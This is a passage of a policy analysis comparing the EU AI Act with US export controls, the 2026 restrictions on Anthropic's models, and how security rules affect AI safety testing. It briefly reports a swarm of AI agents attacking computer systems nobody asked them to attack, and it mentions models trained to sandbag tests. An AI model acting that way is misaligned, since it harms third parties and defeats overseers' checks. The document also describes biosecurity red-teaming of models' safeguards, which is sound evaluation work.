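The city then sends the results to a regulator but does not have to wait for approval. An American company that wants to sell H200s to China cannot ship them until BIS grants a license. The European duty is lighter, and it relies on the city, which already wants to use the system, to judge the system's dangers. The city may also reuse the provider's assessment. The main value of the assessment may be the written record, which would make it harder for the city to claim later that nobody had foreseen a problem.

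### What an affected person can do

The two laws differ most clearly in what they offer someone who is harmed. Under the EU AI Act, a person who loses a loan or a job because of a high-risk system can demand an explanation from the organization that used it. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the act can also complain to a regulator, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15*.

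People who receive an explanation are not necessarily compensated. Regulators may not investigate every complaint, but they can impose large fines. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 11* puts the maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

US export law gives no comparable rights to the people its licensing decisions affect. A Uyghur whom Chinese police track with American technology has no part in the license process and no right to an explanation from BIS. The same is true of a Canadian customer who loses access to a model.

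### The 2026 delay

Many of these protections do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and some national regulators were not ready. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
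| December 2, 2026 | The two new bans, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on sale before August |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in products under Annex I |

The rules for hiring and credit were due in August 2026 but have been delayed by 16 months, to December 2027. The rights assessments are delayed too, because they belong to the same part of the act. The right to an explanation probably has little practical effect until then, since the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply.

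Systems already on the market when the rules begin do not have to comply unless the provider significantly changes their design. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years. Developers update AI products often, so many will lose this protection fairly soon. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

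In December 2026, the AI Act protects a European job applicant mainly against a few extreme practices. Its rules for the largest models are further along.

### The same kind of threshold, with different consequences

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The act's broad definition of systemic risk covers serious harm to public security, health and fundamental rights. The American threshold for model weights, in the now-deleted entry 4E091, was ten times higher, at 10^26. On the assumptions used earlier for the American figure, a developer could reach the European threshold in 100 days with about 2,900 H100s, compared with 29,000 for the American one.

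Engineers can estimate a model's training operations from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, between the two thresholds. BIS would have left this model alone even without the difference in numbers, because 4E091 exempted published weights. The EU exempts many open-weight models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. (Meta has until August 2027 to comply, because it released the model before the duties began.)

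DeepSeek V3 falls below the European threshold. It uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. An efficient model can therefore fall below a fixed threshold, but the Commission can still designate it because of its abilities or reach. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not dangerous, but has to convince the Commission.

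The bigger difference is in what happens above the threshold. BIS would have required a license to send the weights abroad. The EU instead requires the developer to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers that hold it

The EU does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, which may help justify its lower threshold. Setting the threshold too low would make a developer do some unnecessary testing, whereas the same mistake by BIS might have meant that a hospital in Brazil was refused a harmless model.

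The last duty also addresses some of Washington's concerns. Recital 115, part of the act's explanatory introduction, tells developers to consider accidental leaks, unauthorized releases and theft, and suggests securing the weights. In this respect EU law goes further than current US export controls, which govern where a developer may send its weights but generally do not require it to guard them. But the act requires only "adequate" protection, and the recital does not specify a security level like those RAND proposed.

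### How the Commission enforces the duties

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has also been able to demand information, evaluate AI models, require safety measures and have developers restrict or withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and says most relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice.

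On paper, the European Commission could remove a model from the European market much as the US government removed Fable 5 from the world market, but the procedures differ. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. By contrast, the US government sent Anthropic a letter on a Friday evening that did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

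The American procedure is faster, but the European one gives the company a better chance to correct a mistake. Nobody yet knows how well the European procedure would work in an emergency, because the Commission has had these powers for only four months.

### What the act leaves to national security

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private contractor does the work. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the act could hardly have covered these uses. As a result, it has no rules for the uses that most concern American officials, such as AI for weapons and intelligence.

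The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same face recognition software to an army and a police force, the act still covers the police's use of it. Vogiatzoglou adds in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that governments are not entirely exempt from EU law when they impose duties on private companies in the name of national security. If such measures affect a field that EU law governs, the Court of Justice can review them.

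Data protection law fills part of the gap. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, it covers all AI systems except those that process no personal data or only the data of people outside the EU. It therefore protects Europeans better than foreigners. A European intelligence agency that uses AI to sort through messages from another continent would face few limits from either law.

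Foreigners are also less protected when Europe exports AI. The act regulates sales and use inside the EU, so it does not generally stop a European company from selling abroad a system it could not sell at home. A French company could not supply French schools with software that infers pupils' emotions, but only export law could prevent it from supplying schools outside the EU.

### Europe's own export controls

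Regulation 2021/821 is the EU's counterpart to the EAR. Its common list of dual-use items mostly follows what governments have agreed in international export control groups. In 2025 the EU also added advanced computing chips, quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, after Russia and others blocked agreement on new controls. European export law therefore addresses military security as well as rights.

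The EU has no equivalent of BIS. Each member state licenses its own exporters and can add national controls, so the Dutch government, not the European Commission, decides where ASML may sell its machines. This gives the US a reason to negotiate with the Dutch government rather than with the Commission. The arrangement lets governments protect their own security, but exporters in two countries can get different licensing decisions for the same product.

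The regulation's most distinctive feature is its human-rights test for surveillance tools. Before 2021, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the EU could require licenses for unlisted items in three situations: those involving weapons of mass destruction, military use in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment. Article 5 added a fourth, for surveillance tools that may be used in internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

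The National Law Review describes two ways the requirement can arise. In the first, a national authority tells the exporter that a tool is or may be intended for such a use, and the exporter then needs a license. This closely resembles an "is informed" letter from BIS. In the second, an exporter that discovers the danger through its own checks must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a license.

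If an Italian company wants to sell phone-hacking software to a foreign police force and learns that the police have used similar software against opposition journalists, it must report this before the sale. Under the EU regulation, as published by Lexaris, national authorities are to consider the risk of repression in particular when they review surveillance tools.

The test has weaknesses. The regulation defines these tools as products specially designed for covert surveillance, which fits phone-hacking software much better than an AI chip or a general-purpose model. An H200 can analyze stolen messages, but Nvidia did not design it for that. The second route also depends on what the exporter's checks reveal, so a careless company may have less to report than a careful one. American law is stricter about sellers who avoid asking obvious questions.

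The Commission originally wanted a separate list of surveillance tools. Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual Use Regulation to Enter Into Force* notes that the final regulation left it out, though member states may set their own license requirements. With a list, exporters would have known exactly what was covered, but the broader test can cover new tools that nobody has thought to list. In extreme cases, the EU has other options, such as the sanctions mentioned in guidelines from the Council of the EU, which restrict exports of certain surveillance equipment.

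### When the United States has protected rights

The law firm Akin Gump's briefing, *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items*, calls the European test one of the few areas where EU controls cover items that US controls do not. That is fair as a comparison of product lists, but BIS can also restrict these technologies by listing the companies and agencies involved.

In October 2019, BIS added 28 Chinese organizations to the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They included police agencies, the camera maker Hikvision, and two of China's leading face recognition companies, SenseTime and Megvii. BIS thus restricted prominent Chinese AI companies on human-rights grounds three years before it broadly restricted AI chips.

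The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its Entity List against an ally's companies in November 2021, when it added two Israeli spyware makers, NSO Group and Candiru. BIS said that foreign governments had used their tools against journalists, activists and others. In 2023 it amended its rules to confirm that protecting human rights is a foreign policy interest that can justify a listing.

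These listings can change a company's behavior. BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used its products for mass surveillance and censorship. BIS removed the company eight months later, after Sandvine had left dozens of countries and promised to focus on democracies.

But a listing works indirectly. It stopped American companies from supplying NSO without a license and did not stop NSO from selling spyware. Governments can also invoke human rights for other purposes. BIS announced the 2019 listings days before trade talks with China, so its motives may have been mixed. And because the US government treats human rights as a foreign policy interest, it can weigh them against other interests. It apparently did this with security when it added no companies for 13 months while negotiating with Beijing.

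The US and the EU both restrict exports for security, and both have restricted surveillance technology because of how foreign governments use it. A contrast between American security and European rights therefore describes the two governments poorly, although it is reasonable for the chip controls and the AI Act. The stronger contrast is that the AI Act gives some legal rights to the people an AI system affects, while US and EU export laws leave their protection to officials. The AI Act's rights are mainly for people in Europe, and many of them will have to wait until December 2027 for those rights.

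### How American controls divided Europe

The AI Diffusion Rule treated the EU as 27 separate countries. BIS placed ten members, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, among its 18 close allies. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, faced national caps. The Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

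The division fit badly with the single market, in which a company in Warsaw is supposed to compete on equal terms with one in Munich. A large German cloud company could have applied for a trusted status that would have exempted it from Poland's cap. A Polish rival would have had to share the cap or apply for a different status with its own limits.

It would also have made AI infrastructure harder to spread across the EU. In 2025 the Commission proposed "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A gigafactory using H100s would have a combined TPP of about 1.6 billion, twice the 790 million that a capped country could have bought through 2027. Poland could have hosted one only with special approval or if a trusted foreign company built it.

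The caps never took effect, but the 17 countries had learned that belonging to the EU, and in most cases to NATO, did not guarantee access to American chips.

### The loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off all Europeans from both models. When the Commerce Department partly eased the order for American infrastructure operators, a European power company with the same software to defend still had to wait until the order was fully withdrawn.

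In *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, Hsiao (2026) called the order the most aggressive federal intervention yet against a leading generative AI company. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the research firm Gartner said it was the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using. Gartner warned businesses that their suppliers' governments, as well as the suppliers themselves, could now be a risk.

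The AI Act could not help European customers because it sets conditions for companies that serve the EU but does not oblige any company to do so. The EU's influence over American AI depends on developers wanting to sell there and on the US government allowing them to.

The two legal systems could also conflict directly. Suppose a model caused a serious incident in Europe, and BIS then barred its developer from giving any foreigner access. The Commission could demand access to evaluate the model and fine the developer if it refused, but the US government could prosecute the developer for complying. No such conflict arose in June, partly because the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. BIS could resolve the conflict by granting the developer a license to give European regulators access.

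### What technological sovereignty can achieve

The EU launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative in early June, shortly before the order. It aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology, including American AI and cloud services, and to greatly expand European data centers and chip production. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, said Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies on single dominant suppliers, one company or one third country."

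The initiative came before the order, but the order gave its supporters a vivid example. Leaders outside Europe drew similar conclusions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option."

How much sovereignty Europe would gain depends on what it replaces. The table shows what could happen if Washington imposed new controls on European customers.

| What a European company relies on | What it could lose | What would keep working |
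|---|---|---|
| An American hosted model | All access, within hours | Nothing |
| American chips in a European data center | New chips, spare parts and software updates | The installed chips |
| An open-weight model it has downloaded | Later versions, if the developer is American | Its own copy |

A European company can therefore reduce its most immediate risk fairly cheaply by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own servers. The model may be less capable, but no government can withdraw it overnight. Its developer could be European, such as Mistral, or Chinese. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Axios that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses, especially when they are open-source. American officials most want to prevent companies from choosing Chinese models.

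Replacing the chips is much harder. No European company makes a chip that competes with Nvidia's best, and a European design would probably still be made in Taiwan with American tools. Building more data centers in Europe would therefore mean buying more American chips, at least for several years. Those data centers would still give Europe some protection during a dispute, but the next generation of European AI would remain subject to US export law.

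Leicht doubted that the backlash would change American policy, because no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centers or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider. Europe does have some leverage, since American chip companies depend on ASML's machines. But using it would require the Dutch government to put a European dispute ahead of ASML, its largest technology company, and would slow the supply of chips that Europe wants to buy.

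## Do security controls weaken the regulation of AI at home?

The June order that cut Europeans off from Fable 5 also locked out Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who help to test and repair its models. That suggests a wider problem. A government that closes off a technology to protect it may also lose the help of people it needs to regulate it. The argument has three steps:

1. Regulating AI at home depends on foreign researchers and evaluators, joint testing with other governments, shared standards, open evidence, and other states adopting similar rules.
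2. Security controls restrict these things.
3. Security controls therefore weaken regulation at home.

This argument is too broad. A limit on chip exports, an order about who may use a model and a decision to keep findings secret are all security controls, but they have very different effects. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the controls do not help regulation in some other way that offsets the harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that they do help.

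The United States also has less AI regulation to weaken than the argument implies. It has no general federal law on frontier models, so developers do much of the checking through voluntary tests, often with outside help. The table gives a rough judgment of how each kind of control affects that work and any future law.

| What regulation depends on | Chip controls | Limits on who may use a model | Secrecy |
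|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign researchers and evaluators | Little effect | Lock them out unless exempt | Excludes people without clearance |
| Joint testing with other governments | Little effect among allies | Requires a license or exemption | Possible, if governments agree to share |
| Shared standards | Little effect | Some effect | Other countries can't adopt a standard they can't read |
| Open evidence | Almost none | Fewer people can check a developer's claims | Direct loss |
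| Similar rules in other countries | May make China less willing to agree | May make allies less willing to follow the US | Gives them nothing to copy |

### Chip controls and research

An evaluator usually tests a private model by sending it prompts on the developer's servers, so a laboratory in London does not need its own H200s. The EAR do not cover published research, so scientists of any nationality can read and discuss it. Even under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data center can rent several hundred H100s to Chinese customers without a license. Those chips are enough for many safety experiments, although some suppliers now refuse all Chinese business.

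Research on the chips themselves is an exception. A foreign engineer helping design a location check for an American chip may need to see controlled technology, and showing it to them could be a deemed export.

Chip controls could also weaken regulation, mainly by making China less willing to accept limits of its own. This objection is serious, but it concerns diplomacy more than the exchange of research.

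### Limits on access to models

Controls on model access affect evaluators much more directly. British government testers had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards, but under the June order they would have needed a license to repeat a test or check a fix.

The interruption was short, so evaluators may have lost little. Another could do more damage because developers are giving outsiders a larger role. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators with ongoing access much like an employee's. A similar order from the Commerce Department would cut off any evaluator who was a foreign national just when officials considered the model most dangerous.

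### The biosecurity case

Export law was already complicating safety tests before June. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making such weapons more likely. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, wrote it with Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, both former State Department lawyers.

Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their best models often outperformed human experts in biology. Developers therefore test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Evaluators may have the model design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory protocols, or engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one. They also ask it factual questions about weapons and hold long conversations with it about planning an attack. They record any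 dangerous answers and how the evaluators got past the model's safeguards.

Those records can fall under two sets of rules. The EAR cover unpublished information about producing certain pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover biological agents designed or modified for military use and the technical data needed to make them.

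Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, but this exclusion generally does not cover a company's confidential test results. A model trained only on public data can also produce controlled information by combining facts in a new way. An evaluator who shows that output to a foreign colleague, even in the same office, may have exported it.

Suppose an American evaluator in Washington wants to share a model's answer with two colleagues on temporary visas, one British and one Singaporean.

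| The model's answer | British colleague | Singaporean colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from a published textbook | No license | No license |
| An unpublished method of producing ricin | Usually no license | Usually a Commerce Department license |
| An unpublished method of weaponizing anthrax | State Department authorization | State Department authorization |

The colleagues differ in the second row because Britain belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The EAR let American companies share certain biological technology with people from member countries without a license. ITAR has some exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia, but those exemptions exclude controlled information about biological agents.

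An initial license or authorization can take a month or more, while developers under competitive pressure try to finish testing in weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues write that developers must therefore choose between delaying the product, testing with Americans only, and risking criminal penalties.

American researchers also worry about a separate rule in the EAR, which forbids US persons anywhere to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A researcher who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen is trying to prevent such weapons, but could fear that a prosecutor would treat the test as helping to develop them. The three lawyers think the rule should not apply to honest safety testing and want BIS to confirm this.

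Their case is strongest on ITAR, because even the closest allies need authorization. It is weaker on the EAR, because many of the experts they mention come from Canada, Britain and the European Union and often need no Commerce Department license. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under either set of rules. Both agencies can also grant authorizations lasting several years, so a developer with a stable team may face the delay only once.

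The article does not identify an evaluation that a company delayed or cut back because of the rules. Its best evidence of a practical problem is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. OpenAI benefits from lighter regulation, but here it was asking to do more testing.

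The lawyers also cite a paper in *Science* by experts in the United States, Switzerland and Britain. It exposed ways to use AI to evade the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and helped to fix those weaknesses. The paper shows how much foreign experts can contribute, and that at least some of this work can succeed under the existing rules.

Export law can even encourage developers to test their models before release. If a public model gave a foreign user controlled biological information, its developer might be liable for an illegal export. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this theory, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Bloomfield and his colleagues therefore propose keeping the controls but adding narrow exemptions for evaluators.

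### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the executive order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Most of the order's provisions concern cybersecurity, such as protecting government computers and coordinating fixes for software flaws.

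Section 3 concerns models that developers have not yet released. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can:

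- ask whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

Officials had 60 days to design the framework. They reportedly finished in early August, but the administration declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

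### Is the framework a licensing system?

The executive order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Critics argue that developers still need permission in practice.

Their main evidence is what happened after the order against Anthropic, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes as a precedent requiring developers to get the government's permission to release a frontier model. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

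A newsletter, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that incentives can make the framework mandatory in practice without a formal requirement. A developer may refuse the review, but after June it has to consider how officials might respond.

The clause against licensing offers developers little protection. It limits what officials can do under section 3, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department gets its export powers from ECRA, so it could act against Anthropic without contradicting the executive order.

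"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, though two cases are weak evidence of a settled system. The arrangement also lacks many of the features that make a license tolerable to applicants, such as a public standard, a deadline and a way to appeal. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 would at least have put an independent body in charge of licensing.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, warns that secrecy makes favoritism easy. In its hypothetical example, officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The think tank offers no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the government sometimes needs to restrict a dangerous model. It objects that Congress has not authorized the system and that the public cannot examine it.

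These events also count partly against the claim that security controls weaken regulation. Before June, the federal government had little power to delay a model's release. The threat of export controls now gives developers a strong reason to let officials test their models before releasing them. In that sense a security control has strengthened regulation, although outsiders have no way to judge how well the testing works.

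### What secrecy does to shared standards

Officials could keep the hacking test's questions classified while publishing the level of ability that makes a model "covered" and the steps they follow in deciding. There are good reasons to withhold the questions, because they could show attackers which methods work and let developers train their models to score well or badly on purpose.

Until they do, governments such as Britain's or Japan's cannot adopt the American threshold, because they do not know what it is. Companies that want to sell in several countries may have to pass several unrelated tests. American legislators who wanted to improve the system would not know the threshold either.

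Little is public about whether developers in the framework may share models with foreign governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists this among the matters left unclear by the failure to publish the framework. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent. The executive order does not mention foreign governments. It requires "nondisclosure" protections for the access developers give the US government, but this requirement seems to restrict American officials and does not address what a developer may show others.

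Britain is the most important case because developers regularly use its AI Security Institute to test their models. If officials accept the institute as a trusted partner, it could receive a covered model up to 30 days after the Americans do. Otherwise, it might have to wait for public release, when a serious flaw would be much harder to contain.

Joint testing has not stopped altogether. After the June order, American and British testers published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. But K3 is a Chinese model with published weights, so the testers needed nobody's permission. The two allies may therefore find it easier to examine a Chinese model together than an American one.

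### The dispute over cryptography

Secrecy became a more pressing issue in December 2026, after AI models found weaknesses in encryption. The developers handled the two sets of findings very differently.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and a computer checked the proofs. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the US standards but expected the attack to improve. On December 3, the US standards agency said it still had confidence in the standards.

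Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish the other findings, which concern cryptography in use today, but reported the weaknesses to the government. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

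In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

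Publishing some of the findings let outside experts work out within days which systems were safe and advise everyone else to continue moving to the new standards. Only a small group can do the same for the secret findings, so a hospital or bank has to take the companies' word that the public faces no immediate threat.

Publishing methods for breaking encryption immediately could still be a mistake. Security researchers normally tell a software company about a flaw privately and give it time to fix it before they publish. Replacing encryption takes far longer than updating a program, because encryption is built into payment cards, vehicles and industrial equipment that can stay in use for many years. An attacker could use a published method long before most of these had new encryption.

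The NSA's request is a problem because it would affect the research as well as the results. Cryptographers need to look for weaknesses to design better systems, and a pause at two American companies would not stop anyone elsewhere. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret longer than public safety requires. A decision that involved the standards agency and outside cryptographers with clearance would be easier to trust.

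Secrecy need not exclude allies. Britain's cybersecurity agency publicly distinguished the lattice papers from the unpublished discoveries, so it evidently knew something about both.

### The case for keeping the circle small

Every additional person with access to a secret adds a chance of a leak. If each outside organization that receives a dangerous finding has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 percent with five organizations and about 33 percent with 20. The quick leak of Meta's Llama weights suggests that 2 percent could be too low.

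This argument applies most strongly to model weights and detailed weapons instructions, and less to ordinary testing. An evaluator who sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers never gets the weights, and can often report that the model failed a test without including the dangerous answer. Governments can therefore keep secrets from most people while letting foreign experts do much of their work.

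### Amodei's argument for pacing

Amodei offers a different defense of security controls. He believes that denying China chips gives the United States time to regulate its own developers.

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies improve AI models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

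Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, outlined a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing by outsiders
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- power to pace the frontier itself

He still rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls".

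Export controls affect domestic regulation through the size of the American lead. If American developers slow down to take precautions while Chinese developers do not, the lead shrinks. Controls that slow China let American developers take the same precautions and lose less of their lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei as arguing that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. To protect that lead, Amodei supports the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

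### How much restraint can the lead pay for?

Amodei wrote that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided to delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates what such measures would achieve. One is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones.

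| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days before AI reaches dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research |
| A waiting period of 60–90 days for each improved model | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research |

These are median forecasts from an uncertain model, but they show how the delay from each precaution compares with the lead. A two-month delay would use up a third of a six-month lead, or a sixth of a 12-month lead. Lifland estimates that the longer waiting period would delay the later point, when AI could do nearly all office work, by 3.5 to 5 months, which could use up most of a six-month lead.

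So Amodei's argument holds for modest restraint if the controls protect the lead, though how much of the present gap they explain is unknown. It does not hold for the amount Lifland considers necessary. He thinks that making the risk very small would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than any plausible American lead, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed, while trying to slow China down. At that point he might support controls similar to Amodei's, but Amodei would keep the controls during negotiations.

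### Does denial make an agreement harder?

Critics of Amodei's approach doubt that China will negotiate with a country that is trying to keep it behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Chinese leaders might see an American safety proposal as one more way to preserve that advantage. They could also ask why they should accept chip inspections while Washington denies them the chips.

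Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. But they conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI in order to get a mutual agreement. On this view, controls can help negotiations if China can escape them by agreeing to limits.

That condition creates a problem for the bills Amodei supports. The AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act would take decisions away from the president. This would make it hard to offer China relief in exchange for verified restraint, so China would have less reason to agree.

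It is also unclear what relief China would value. Beijing has been limiting imports of the H200, so an offer of more chips might win few concessions. Chipmaking machines would probably be more attractive, but China could keep using them to make chips for decades after an agreement collapsed.

The evidence so far doesn't support the strongest claim, that controls rule out cooperation. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These steps accompanied a state visit in September, when chip restrictions had been in force for almost four years. But a hotline requires very little of either government. China might well demand an end to the controls in return for an agreement to slow development, which would require much more.

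In a separate article about the dialogue, the Center for American Progress argues that an agreement would depend on mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. The Cold War offers some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons while restricting trade with each other. But nuclear missiles were much easier to count than improvements to a training method. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, Hal Brands also calls for reciprocal Chinese restraint.

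Others object to leaving most countries out of the discussion. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations process on verifying the safety of frontier AI, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks. It also proposes giving an international body the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. The body would need access to private models, and neither the United States nor China has shown any sign of granting it. Inspectors from exposed states could more realistically begin with open-weight models, which they can test without permission.

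### Designs that could ease the conflict

Some of these conflicts come from the way officials have written the controls, and they could write them differently.

| Change | What it would improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt approved evaluators from allied countries | Access to foreign experts, joint testing | More people hold dangerous information |
| Grant general licenses for safety tests | Speed | Hard to define a genuine test |
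| Publish criteria but keep test questions secret | Shared standards, public scrutiny | Developers may aim just below the threshold |
| Require reasons, time limits and court review | Correction of mistakes | Officials may act more slowly |
| Offer to ease controls in return for verified limits | Talks with China | Hard to restore controls after a violation |

**Exemptions for evaluators.** Bloomfield and colleagues propose matching exceptions in the EAR and ITAR for approved organizations. The government could limit the exceptions to people from low-risk countries, require background screening and records, and conduct audits. The lawyers also want guaranteed response times for license requests and guidance stating that honest testing does not break the rules on US persons. The guidance would be the quickest improvement because it would reassure testers without releasing any new information.

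Officials could also exempt employees and allied evaluators from any future order against a model, starting on its first day. In June, Anthropic's foreign staff waited two weeks to regain access to Mythos 5. A foreign spy might misuse the exemption, but people already working on the model could have learned a great deal about it before the order.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 shows that officials can publish a test's method and scores without revealing all the questions. The NSA could do the same for its hacking test, perhaps leaving out the most sensitive scores.

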